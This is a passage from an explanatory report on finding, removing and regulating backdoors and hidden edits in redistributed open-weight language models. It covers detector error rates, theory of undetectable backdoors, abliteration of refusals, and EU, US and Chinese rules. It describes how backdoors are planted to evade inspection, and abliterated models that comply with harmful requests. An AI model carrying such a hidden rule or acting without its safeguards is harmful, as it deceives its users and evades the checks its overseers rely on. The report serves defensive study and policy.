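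A company that screens hundreds of models could still use such a scanner. Each scan took between 7 and 146 seconds. A positive result would justify rejecting or investigating a model, but the company couldn't use the scanner to approve one.

### Choosing a method

*SilentCall* points out that defences differ in what the defender needs. Some need the weights, and some need clean data or the original training examples. Guardrails that monitor an agent's actions need none of these, but they work only while the agent is in use.

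| What the inspector has | Suitable method | Cost | What it could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model and example tasks | Bulut's comparison of token probabilities | A few runs of each model | Changed words that leak into ordinary answers |
| A GPU and a stored baseline | AMS | 10 to 40 seconds | Removed or weakened safety training |
| A clean related model and enough GPUs to train it | Activation-matched fine-tuning | A short training run per reference | Rules whose condition has a recognisable subject |
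| Only the copy and a GPU | Microsoft's scanner | 510 generated texts and a search, without training | Fixed triggers learned from poisoned examples |
| Only the copy and a few minutes | Tanveer's scanner | 7 to 146 seconds | Rare tokens that produce tool requests |
| A suspected subject | Prompts on both sides of the suspected condition | Some writing and a few thousand answers | A rule about that subject |

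Imitation takes by far the most computing resources of these methods. Training all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 128 gigabytes in total, more than most single GPUs have. Imitation is also the only method in the table that needs neither poisoned examples nor a particular kind of output to suggest a subject the inspector hadn't thought of.

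### Testing the example copy

The inspector should test the declared rule first, because its effects would otherwise appear in every later test. Messenger's paired prompts are a good model. "How do I get out of my lease early?" is a request for legal advice, and "How do I get out of bed early?" is not. Borderline requests are more informative, and the inspector could ask the copy to define a legal term, summarise a contract, explain a tax form or write a scene in which a lawyer advises a client. The declared rule, "Refuses requests for legal advice", doesn't settle how the copy should respond to any of these.

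The inspector must also run the same prompts through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for comparison. The inspector can check the copy's refusal rates against the declared ones, which are 431 of 500 for legal prompts and 9 of 500 for others. If the rates on new prompts differ greatly, the declaration is wrong or the publisher chose test prompts that gave favourable results.

For a sharper test, the inspector can score every prompt with the published condition vector and plot the share of refusals against the score. The declared rule reaches half strength at a score of 0.3, so refusals should become common around there. If the copy refuses a prompt that scores 0.05 and Instruct answers it, the declared rule probably does not explain the refusal.

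Next, the inspector can look for other subjects that the copy refuses, for example with 20 prompts on each of 100 subjects outside law. At the declared rate of 1.8%, most subjects would have no refusals. If misfires are random, the chance that any of the 100 subjects would have four or more is about 4%. Misfires will actually cluster in subjects close to law, such as tax, but four refusals about a rival company's products would need explaining. The test is quick because refusals come early in an answer. Generating the first 60 tokens of 4,000 answers, half from each model, would take about 20 minutes at 202 tokens per second, and less if the program handles several prompts at once.

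Counting refusals will miss a second rule that does something other than refuse, so the inspector also has to read answers or compare activations. AMS takes less than a minute and would show whether someone had weakened the safety training in general. Instruct is the natural reference for the imitation method. As with WeightWatch, the training prompts should include plenty of legal questions, or legal topics will fill the top of the ranking. Training should also absorb much of the difference that 4-bit rounding makes on every prompt.

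Rules with two conditions are easy to overlook. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models changed its behaviour only if the user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position. Testing 100 subjects and 50 kinds of user separately takes 150 sets of prompts, but testing every combination takes 5,000. Imitation helps because prompts that meet only one condition may score high.

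If the second rule responds to a random string and its author wrote it directly into the weights, none of these tests is likely to find it, because the string has no neighbouring topics and the model has no poisoned examples to repeat. It is then better to start from a trace in the weights. If the weight difference shows a sixth altered neuron, the inspector can run each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary through the copy and see which ones activate that neuron most. This might also reveal a trigger made of several tokens, if parts of it activate the neuron at least weakly.

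## How often the checks err and what they cannot rule out

When backdoors are rare, most of the models a check flags can be clean, even if its error rates are low. In Bulut's test, GPT-6 Astra read a page about each model's weights and flagged 85% of backdoored models and 2.2% of clean ones. Suppose a hub ran this check on 100,000 models, of which 1 in 10,000 had a backdoor (nobody knows the real share). It would flag eight or nine of the ten backdoored models and about 2,200 clean ones, so only about one flag in 260 would be correct. If each flag took a specialist a day to investigate, one person would need about ten years to get through them all.

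A buyer with a single supplier can use the same rates differently. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.85/0.022, or about 39. A pass multiplies them by 0.15/0.978, or about 0.15. What the buyer should believe afterwards depends on the chance of a backdoor before the check:

| Chance before the check | After a pass | After a flag | After flags from two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
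| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015% | 0.4% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.15% | 28% | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.7% | 81% | 99% |

A bank that gets the example copy from an anonymous account might reasonably assume a 1 in 100 chance of a backdoor before running the check, because someone may want to attack a bank. If a backdoor would cost the bank 1,000 times as much as finding another copy, it should reject any copy with more than a 0.1% chance of having one. It would then reject the example copy even after the copy passed the check. A hobbyist with little to lose could keep a flagged copy, since it is still probably clean.

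### Adding a second check

The last column of the table assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it. If the hub flagged a model only when both checks did, it would flag about 7 backdoored models and 48 clean ones. The bank might prefer to reject a copy if either check flags it, which would catch 98% of backdoored models but also reject 4.4% of clean ones.

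Two checks that use the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Bulut had both Astra and a short script examine the pages for 960 clean models. Astra flagged 12 and the script flagged 61. If their errors were independent, the expected number of models flagged by both would be less than one, but both flagged the same eight. A chance pattern on a page can trigger both checks. Counting only models flagged by both would therefore give about 830 false alarms per 100,000 clean models, compared with about 80 if the errors were independent.

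Asking the same reviewer again helps even less. Astra gave the same verdict on all 31 pages it reviewed twice. When Bulut changed the description of what the fine-tune was allowed to do, Astra still flagged five of the seven ordinary clean models it had wrongly flagged before.

A check that uses different evidence is more useful. Comparing each model's token probabilities with those of its base model caught all seven backdoored models that Astra had missed when examining the weights, but missed one that the weight check had caught. Together, the two checks caught all 47. Both require the right base model, so an inspector who picked the wrong one could invalidate both results.

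### How far the published tests carry

The 85% detection rate applies only to backdoors that redirect web requests. The same check never detected a one-character change to the address, and repeating it wouldn't help. If half of all real backdoors were of a kind the check can't detect, a pass would cut the odds that a model has a backdoor by about half at most.

Even for the redirect, the detection rate depended on the share of poisoned examples in the training data. Astra caught 15 of 16 backdoors when that share was 22%, but only 11 of 16 when it was 4%. Bulut didn't test lower shares, which an attacker might well use.

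Most of these results come from a model with 270 million weights. In a small test on models with 1 billion weights, Astra caught all nine backdoored models and flagged none of the 27 clean ones. The script, using the threshold Bulut had set on the smaller model, flagged 17 of the 27 clean models. Error rates can therefore change a lot with model size, and the example copy is eight times the size of the 1-billion-weight models.

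False positive rates are uncertain because testers rarely use many clean models. The table gives the highest rate that is still consistent with each result at 95% confidence:

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Highest plausible rate | False alarms per 100,000 clean models at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, from the weights | 7 of 320 | 4.1% | 4,100 |
| Huang and colleagues, removed refusals | 0 of 21 | 13% | 13,000 |
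| Bullwinkel and colleagues, trigger search | 0 of 13 | 21% | 21,000 |
| Zeng and colleagues, edited neurons | 3 of 31 | 23% | 23,000 |

To show that a check wrongly flags fewer than 1 clean model in 10,000, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm.

An honest version of the example copy contains a conditional rule, so the best clean models for measuring false positives are ones with a harmless conditional rule. Bulut tested Astra on 16 of these, with rules like renaming a variable when a phrase appears. Astra flagged none of them, but the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. Bulut knows of no other detector that has been tested on clean models with a narrow rule that changes the output.

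Most of the attackers in these tests did not know about the check. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which attackers who know about a detector learn to suppress the traces it detects.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

For some models, better detectors cannot end this cycle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any application, for example in the last digits of the amount, and get the answer it wants.

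A backdoor is undetectable in the paper's sense if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. The paper proves separate results for two kinds of access.

With query access, the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. The company can then backdoor any classifier undetectably if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they are enough to build digital signatures. The backdoored classifier gives a different answer from the original only if the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the key. Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find such an input, but it may reveal the signature check.

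With weight access, the bank can read every number in the model and all the training data. This is a much stronger test, and the proof covers only two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as much post-quantum cryptography does. For random ReLU networks, it assumes that no efficient method can solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates of noisy data.

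In both cases, the company tampers only with the random numbers and leaves the training program and data unaltered. An attestation of the training run would therefore not reveal the tampering unless it also showed where the random numbers came from.

However, the backdoor in the Fourier network may be of little use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better. The paper describes a stronger backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The key lets its holder find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. Networks with and without this backdoor are so close statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.

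*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to language models with weight access. The proof needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. It also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and it assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too. The construction is theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical. Ordinary open-weight models like Llama aren't obfuscated, so an obfuscated copy would stand out.

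*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attackers installed a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a much harder rule, neither did better than chance.

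The defender in this theorem already has examples that contain the trigger, which the inspector of the example copy lacks. The theorem also doesn't cover edits made directly to the weights. Kaneko points to earlier work that built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that nobody could find an input that sets off the backdoor. An inspector may still be able to notice that someone has changed the weights.

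### Comparing a copy with a trusted original

The undetectability theorems apply when an inspector has no original model to compare against. An inspector who has the original release can subtract its weights from the copy's and see that something changed. If the publisher declared an exact set of changes, and applying them to the original doesn't reproduce the copy, the inspector can reject the copy without knowing what the difference does.

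This is a good reply to some of the theorems but not to others:

| Result | Models covered | What comparison with a trusted original would show |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, query access | Any classifier | The added signature check |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, weight access | Two types with one random hidden layer | Nothing, because there is no earlier clean model |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | That someone obfuscated the model |
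| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Nothing, for the same reason as in the second row |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | A change that looks like harmless noise |

The last row is the hardest case for the reply because the attacker starts from an existing clean model, as the editor of a redistributed copy does. Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient test can reliably tell their backdoored classifier from the original with random noise added, assuming sparse PCA is computationally hard. The noisy version is clean because it gives the same answers as the original. Even an inspector with the original weights can therefore tell only that someone altered them, perhaps innocently.

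The publisher's declaration then becomes decisive, because a publisher who claimed to have changed nothing would have no honest explanation for the noise. A publisher of a compressed copy could blame small differences on rounding, but only if nobody could repeat the compression exactly. The proof covers image classifiers and a particular kind of noise, so it doesn't show that rounding can hide a rule in a language model this well.

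A large fine-tune hides an edit better. Suppose the example copy's publisher had declared further training on 50,000 legal conversations. Nearly every weight would differ from Meta's, and nobody could recompute the correct values exactly. The comparison would show that the model had changed, which the publisher had already declared. A crude edit might still stand out, but one that resembled ordinary training might not.

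Comparison can also miss a second rule inside a small declared edit, as in Mendoza-Smith's altered repair. Its total change was 49% larger than the honest repair's, but a user would need the honest repair to know that the change was larger than it should be.

The comparison is useless if the original is suspect, so someone who trusts the example copy after a perfect rebuild is also trusting Meta.

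### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. One of its examples is a program that adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but sometimes gives wrong answers. To compute 17 + 25 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks for 17 + 40 and 25 − 40. The program answers 57 and 85, then adds these to get 42. An attacker who corrupted only the answer to 17 + 25 gains nothing, because the user never asks for it. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer corrects occasional errors.

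Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. Nobody has shown how to split a legal question into random questions whose answers combine into the right answer. People therefore try cruder methods for language models.

**Further training** sometimes weakens a backdoor, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent doesn't change. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) concludes that whether a backdoor survives in practice depends partly on how the attacker trained it.

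In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods often failed to suppress unknown backdoors while keeping the model useful. They had more success planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger. Backdoors with the same goal shift the activations in similar directions, so removing one also weakens the other. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these shifts was 0.6 to 0.8, even for different types of trigger. The method greatly reduced the success of unknown backdoors in models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do.

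If the trigger is known, a defender can edit the weights to remove the direction the trigger adds to the activations. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) did this without further training in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* and reduced the success rate of code-injection backdoors to zero. But the backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it made the model less safe unless they preserved four refusal directions. The same overlap could be a problem in the example copy, because its declared rule is a refusal.

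Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, works if the backdoor depends on fewer weights than the model's useful abilities do. *ToxScreen* (2026) found this true of some backdoors that suppress refusals, but another kind was spread at least as widely across the weights as general ability. In one test, pruning across the whole model cut the backdoor's success rate to about 2%, but it also cut accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested another pruning method on five model configurations, and it failed or damaged the model in four of them.

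Requantizing a model rounds its weights again, which might destroy a delicate edit. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on models that process both images and text, after language models had edited backdoors into their weights. In one edited content filter, the backdoor still worked every time at both 4 and 8 bits. In other cases, rounding broke both the backdoor and the model. The unedited models still worked after the same rounding, so a copy is suspect if rounding breaks it but not its base model. The example copy already has 4-bit weights, so any hidden rule in it either survived rounding once or was added afterwards.

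An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether any of these removal methods worked. Rebuilding the example copy from Meta's release and the declared numbers is safer, because it leaves out any change the publisher made to other weights.

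## Who could require these checks, and what each regime would catch

An inspector needs the exact numbers the publisher changed to rebuild the example copy, and the publisher can keep them private. Four arrangements could change that. Publishers could voluntarily sign and declare their edits, hubs could check models before listing them, independent rebuilders and auditors could publish results, or a law or a large buyer could require publishers to declare their edits.

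| Regime | Who pays | Who can cheat | Undisclosed edits it would catch | Effect on small publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary signing and declaration | The publisher | The publisher, by leaving an edit out | Only edits that someone else makes after signing | None, since they can ignore it |
| Checks by the hub | The hub and its customers | A publisher who learns to pass the check, or an insider at the hub | With a rebuild, any change beyond the declared numbers; with a malware scan, none in the weights | Little work if the check is automatic, but a copy without a badge may lose users |
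| Independent rebuilders and auditors | Volunteers, donors or buyers | An auditor who depends on the publisher's fees | Any change beyond the declared numbers, if the inputs are public | Free credibility for those who release their inputs |
| Legal duty or purchasing condition | The publisher, the buyer and the regulator | Anonymous publishers and those abroad | None directly, but somebody has a reason to check and a liar risks a penalty | The heaviest burden, unless the law exempts them |

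None of the four would catch a second behaviour inside the declared numbers, like the one in Mendoza-Smith's altered repair.

### What Hugging Face checks

Voluntary signing is rare outside a few large companies. The hub is better placed to check, because every upload passes through it. But Hugging Face scans for malware, not weight edits, and it doesn't verify the base model that a publisher names.

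*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the hub also has a content policy, which prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy is less clear about "abliterated" models, which are edited to remove refusals, usually by subtracting a direction from the weights. In July, the hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

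In early October, Hugging Face took down an edited copy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The copy's name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed up, though users had to accept conditions to download it. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not others.

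If the label was the reason, the publisher would have been better off writing a vaguer one. Enforcement that relies on labels discourages honest declarations and misses undeclared edits. If a publisher secretly weakened the refusals in the example copy, the hub would have no tag to act on.

Hugging Face could run Bin Adil and Aamir's base-model test on all 2.67 million public models in about 37 days with only 100 machines, since the test takes about two minutes per model. This would expose many models that list the wrong base model, but hardly any small edits. To catch those, Hugging Face would have to rebuild the copies from the original release. Any badge it awards should also name the check behind it. Others can test the claim "Matches a rebuild from Meta's release", whereas users may take "verified" to mean that the model is safe.

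NVIDIA may soon own the hub. It confirmed in September that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and the deal is due to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). In late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). NVIDIA responded that Hugging Face will keep working with other cloud and chip providers (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, 2026).

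NVIDIA already signs every model in its own catalogue, so it might bring signing to the hub. But it also makes the GPUs whose signed reports support many attestations. It could then publish a model, host it and vouch for the hardware that tested it, so a careful buyer would want at least one check that doesn't depend on NVIDIA.

### Paying for independent checks

Debian's rebuilders show that independent checking can work without a law requiring it, but they have a record of each build environment, and popular GGUF repositories don't provide one. Outside rebuilders can therefore check a GGUF copy only if its publisher cooperates or they guess the build settings correctly.

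Volunteers would probably start with the most popular copies, where one result helps many people. A small bank that uses an obscure copy would have to pay for its own check. If the publisher pays instead, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and the publisher can try several auditors and show only the best report. Auditors could make it harder to hide the other reports by announcing each job in a public log before they start, so that a missing result would be visible.

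Such pressure is less of a risk with bit-for-bit rebuilds, because anyone can repeat one and expose an auditor who lied. An auditor's opinion that five neurons do only what the publisher declared is much harder to check.

### When an editor takes on duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever puts the model on the EU market under their own name, so the uploader, not the hub, is normally responsible for an upload. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider.

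The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks the Act associates with the most advanced models. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A modifier who can't find out or estimate that amount uses a third of $10^{23}$ operations instead, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original has systemic risk.

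A small edit falls far below this line. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the line is at about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. A fine-tuner would have to train the model on another five trillion tokens to cross it. The publisher runs 4,200 prompts through the model to extract the example copy's condition vector. If each prompt has 50 tokens, this takes about $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations, 70 million times fewer than the line.

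A hidden rule that switches off the safety limits would need just as little computing. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, a lawyer could argue that adding such a rule to a very large model significantly changes the model's systemic risk. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

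Someone who did count as a provider after modifying a model would have to document only the modification, including any new sources of training data. Leaving a steering edit out of that documentation would probably breach the Act. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write this documentation unless the model has systemic risk, but the European Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users. Llama 3.1's licence has such a limit, at 700 million monthly users, so a copy of the model would probably not be exempt.

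The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the office to try informal talks first. These powers concern providers, so they don't cover most people who publish edited copies.

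A bank that used the example copy to build its own system for judging loan applications would be that system's provider under the Act. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their providers to protect them against manipulated data and pre-trained components, where appropriate. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed this requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, the bank would have a legal reason to check the copy, even though the publisher has no duty to help.

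### Model files under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Most of the rules apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report within 24 hours any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting.

It is unclear whether a model file is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. However, the chat template in a GGUF file is a short script, which may count as code. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 and does not mention model weights. According to the summary, later guidance may explain how the Act fits with the AI Act.

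Even if weights count as software, the Act would not cover most free copies, because giving software away does not legally count as placing it on the market. The exceptions include free software that the publisher uses to make money from other products, and software that requires users to provide personal data for purposes such as advertising. An organisation that offers both a free and a paid version has lighter duties for the free one, and an individual who offers both has no duties for the free one.

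For products within its scope, the Act has a better test for small edits than the AI Act. Someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer. A modification can be substantial if it changes the product's purpose or significantly changes its security risk, regardless of how much computing it took. A backdoor in a single neuron could therefore count if the law treats the file as software and the publisher supplies it commercially.

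The rule on components is likely to matter more in practice. A manufacturer that builds a third party's component into its own product must exercise due diligence, even if the component is free. It must also keep a bill of materials covering at least the main components. A company that sold an office program containing the example copy would have to check the copy to some extent, but the Act doesn't specify what that means for compressed weights. Checking the signature and scanning for malware might satisfy a regulator's inspector but would miss a hidden rule.

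Sharif treats hosted models as products under the Act, but according to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance excludes software that runs remotely and that users merely access.

### The United States and China

In August 2026, the US government introduced a voluntary framework for pre-release safety checks on new models. According to the Chinese-language report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026), the framework excludes open-source models, and no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. CISA's guidance on bills of materials is also voluntary.

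Federal purchasing could be a stronger way to require these checks. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide rule that required software suppliers to attest to secure development practices, and let each agency decide what to ask for. An agency could therefore require an edit declaration in its contracts. A supplier who knowingly lied in the declaration to get paid would risk triple damages under the False Claims Act. Outside government contracts, a company that falsely claimed "no other edits" when selling a copy might violate the general ban on deceptive business practices.

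China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Someone who only uploads weights may not count as providing a service. China's Cybersecurity Law also forbids suppliers of network products to install malicious programs, but it is doubtful that a few altered weights count as a program.

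| Rule | Would an undisclosed steering edit breach it? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties of model providers | Almost certainly not, because the edit uses too little computing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Possibly, by the firm that built the system without adequate protection |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, mainly from December 2027 | Possibly, if weights count as software and the supply is commercial |
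| US voluntary framework | No |
| US contract with a declaration clause | Yes, if the supplier declared that there were no other edits |
| China's 2023 measures | Not by itself, though a service that ran the model could breach the content rules |

### The dispute over mandatory provenance

Free-software developers had much of this argument over the Cyber Resilience Act. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, writes that the 2022 proposal alarmed them because it left "commercial activity" unclear, so a volunteer could have ended up with a manufacturer's duties. The final text and the July guidance spare individual contributors and projects that make no money. But in September the EU still had no official technical standards for complying with the Act, and no way for free-software projects to attest to their security. That uncertainty will probably lead people who compress models in their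 spare time to stop, since they can't pay lawyers to deal with it as a large firm can.

The Commission made a similar argument for the AI Act's high threshold, saying it lets most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". Documentation takes a small publisher about as long as a large one, so it uses a larger share of the small publisher's time. If many small publishers stopped publishing, users would depend more on a few companies, and fewer people would be able to rebuild and compare copies.

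Critics of the voluntary approach point to publishers that openly sell modified models, such as the startup Abliteration, which sells a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight, 商傳媒 reports. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is a different matter. In one test, Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after its safety restrictions were removed.

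Others see abliteration as legitimate. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, said it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, felt "a bit torn".

All of them were discussing edits that publishers advertise. The case against voluntary labels is stronger for hidden edits, because publishers who hide edits won't volunteer to declare them. But a dishonest publisher can also write "none" under "other edits" on a compulsory form. Requiring a declaration helps only if somebody checks it and can find the publisher afterwards, since anonymous accounts are hard to fine.

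A duty on the organisation that uses the copy avoids this problem, since an organisation such as a bank is easy to find and has a lot to lose. It could still favour large firms, because a cautious bank may refuse anything from a publisher it doesn't know. Public rebuild results would reduce this effect. If three independent rebuilders get the same file from Meta's release, it matters much less whether the publisher is IBM or a student.

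### A duty that grows with use and reach

One compromise is to require more as a copy reaches more people or affects more serious decisions. The thresholds and costs below are illustrative.

| Copy | Duty | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free, with few downloads | None for the publisher; the hub records the hash and estimates the base model | Two minutes of the hub's computing |
| Sold, or downloaded more than 10,000 times a month | The publisher declares the base model, the build settings and the changed numbers; the hub or an independent body rebuilds the copy | An hour or two for the publisher if the tools record the settings; about 13 minutes of computing for an 8-billion-weight model |
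| Used in decisions about loans, medical care or public services | The user obtains a matching rebuild, has someone inspect the declared numbers and tests the model | Several days of a specialist's time, which users of the same file could share |

The last tier has to depend on how a copy is used, because an attacker targeting one bank needs only one download. The middle tier protects ordinary users of popular copies, who would find that checking a copy themselves costs far more than the copy is worth.

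Explaining the mismatches would take much longer than rebuilding the copies. Rebuilding 10,000 copies at 13 minutes each would keep one machine busy for about 90 days. If one copy in eight didn't match, as in Liu and Tsai's tests after they had supplied the missing settings, someone would have 1,250 mismatches to investigate. At a day each, this is more than five years of work for one person, so the publisher should have to explain a mismatch first.

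A dishonest publisher could evade the scheme by spreading a copy over several accounts to keep each below the threshold, or by moving to a hub that doesn't take part. A copy could also do a lot of damage before it became popular enough for anyone to rebuild it. Honest publishers whose hobby projects suddenly became popular would need a few months to comply, and a hub could label their copies "not rebuilt" in the meantime instead of removing them.

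One simpler option is for more developers to release official 4-bit copies, as IBM does. Another is for governments to pay for public rebuilding services and put no duty on publishers. Either would help people who want a plain compressed model, but someone who wants the example copy's legal-advice rule would still have to get the numbers from its publisher.
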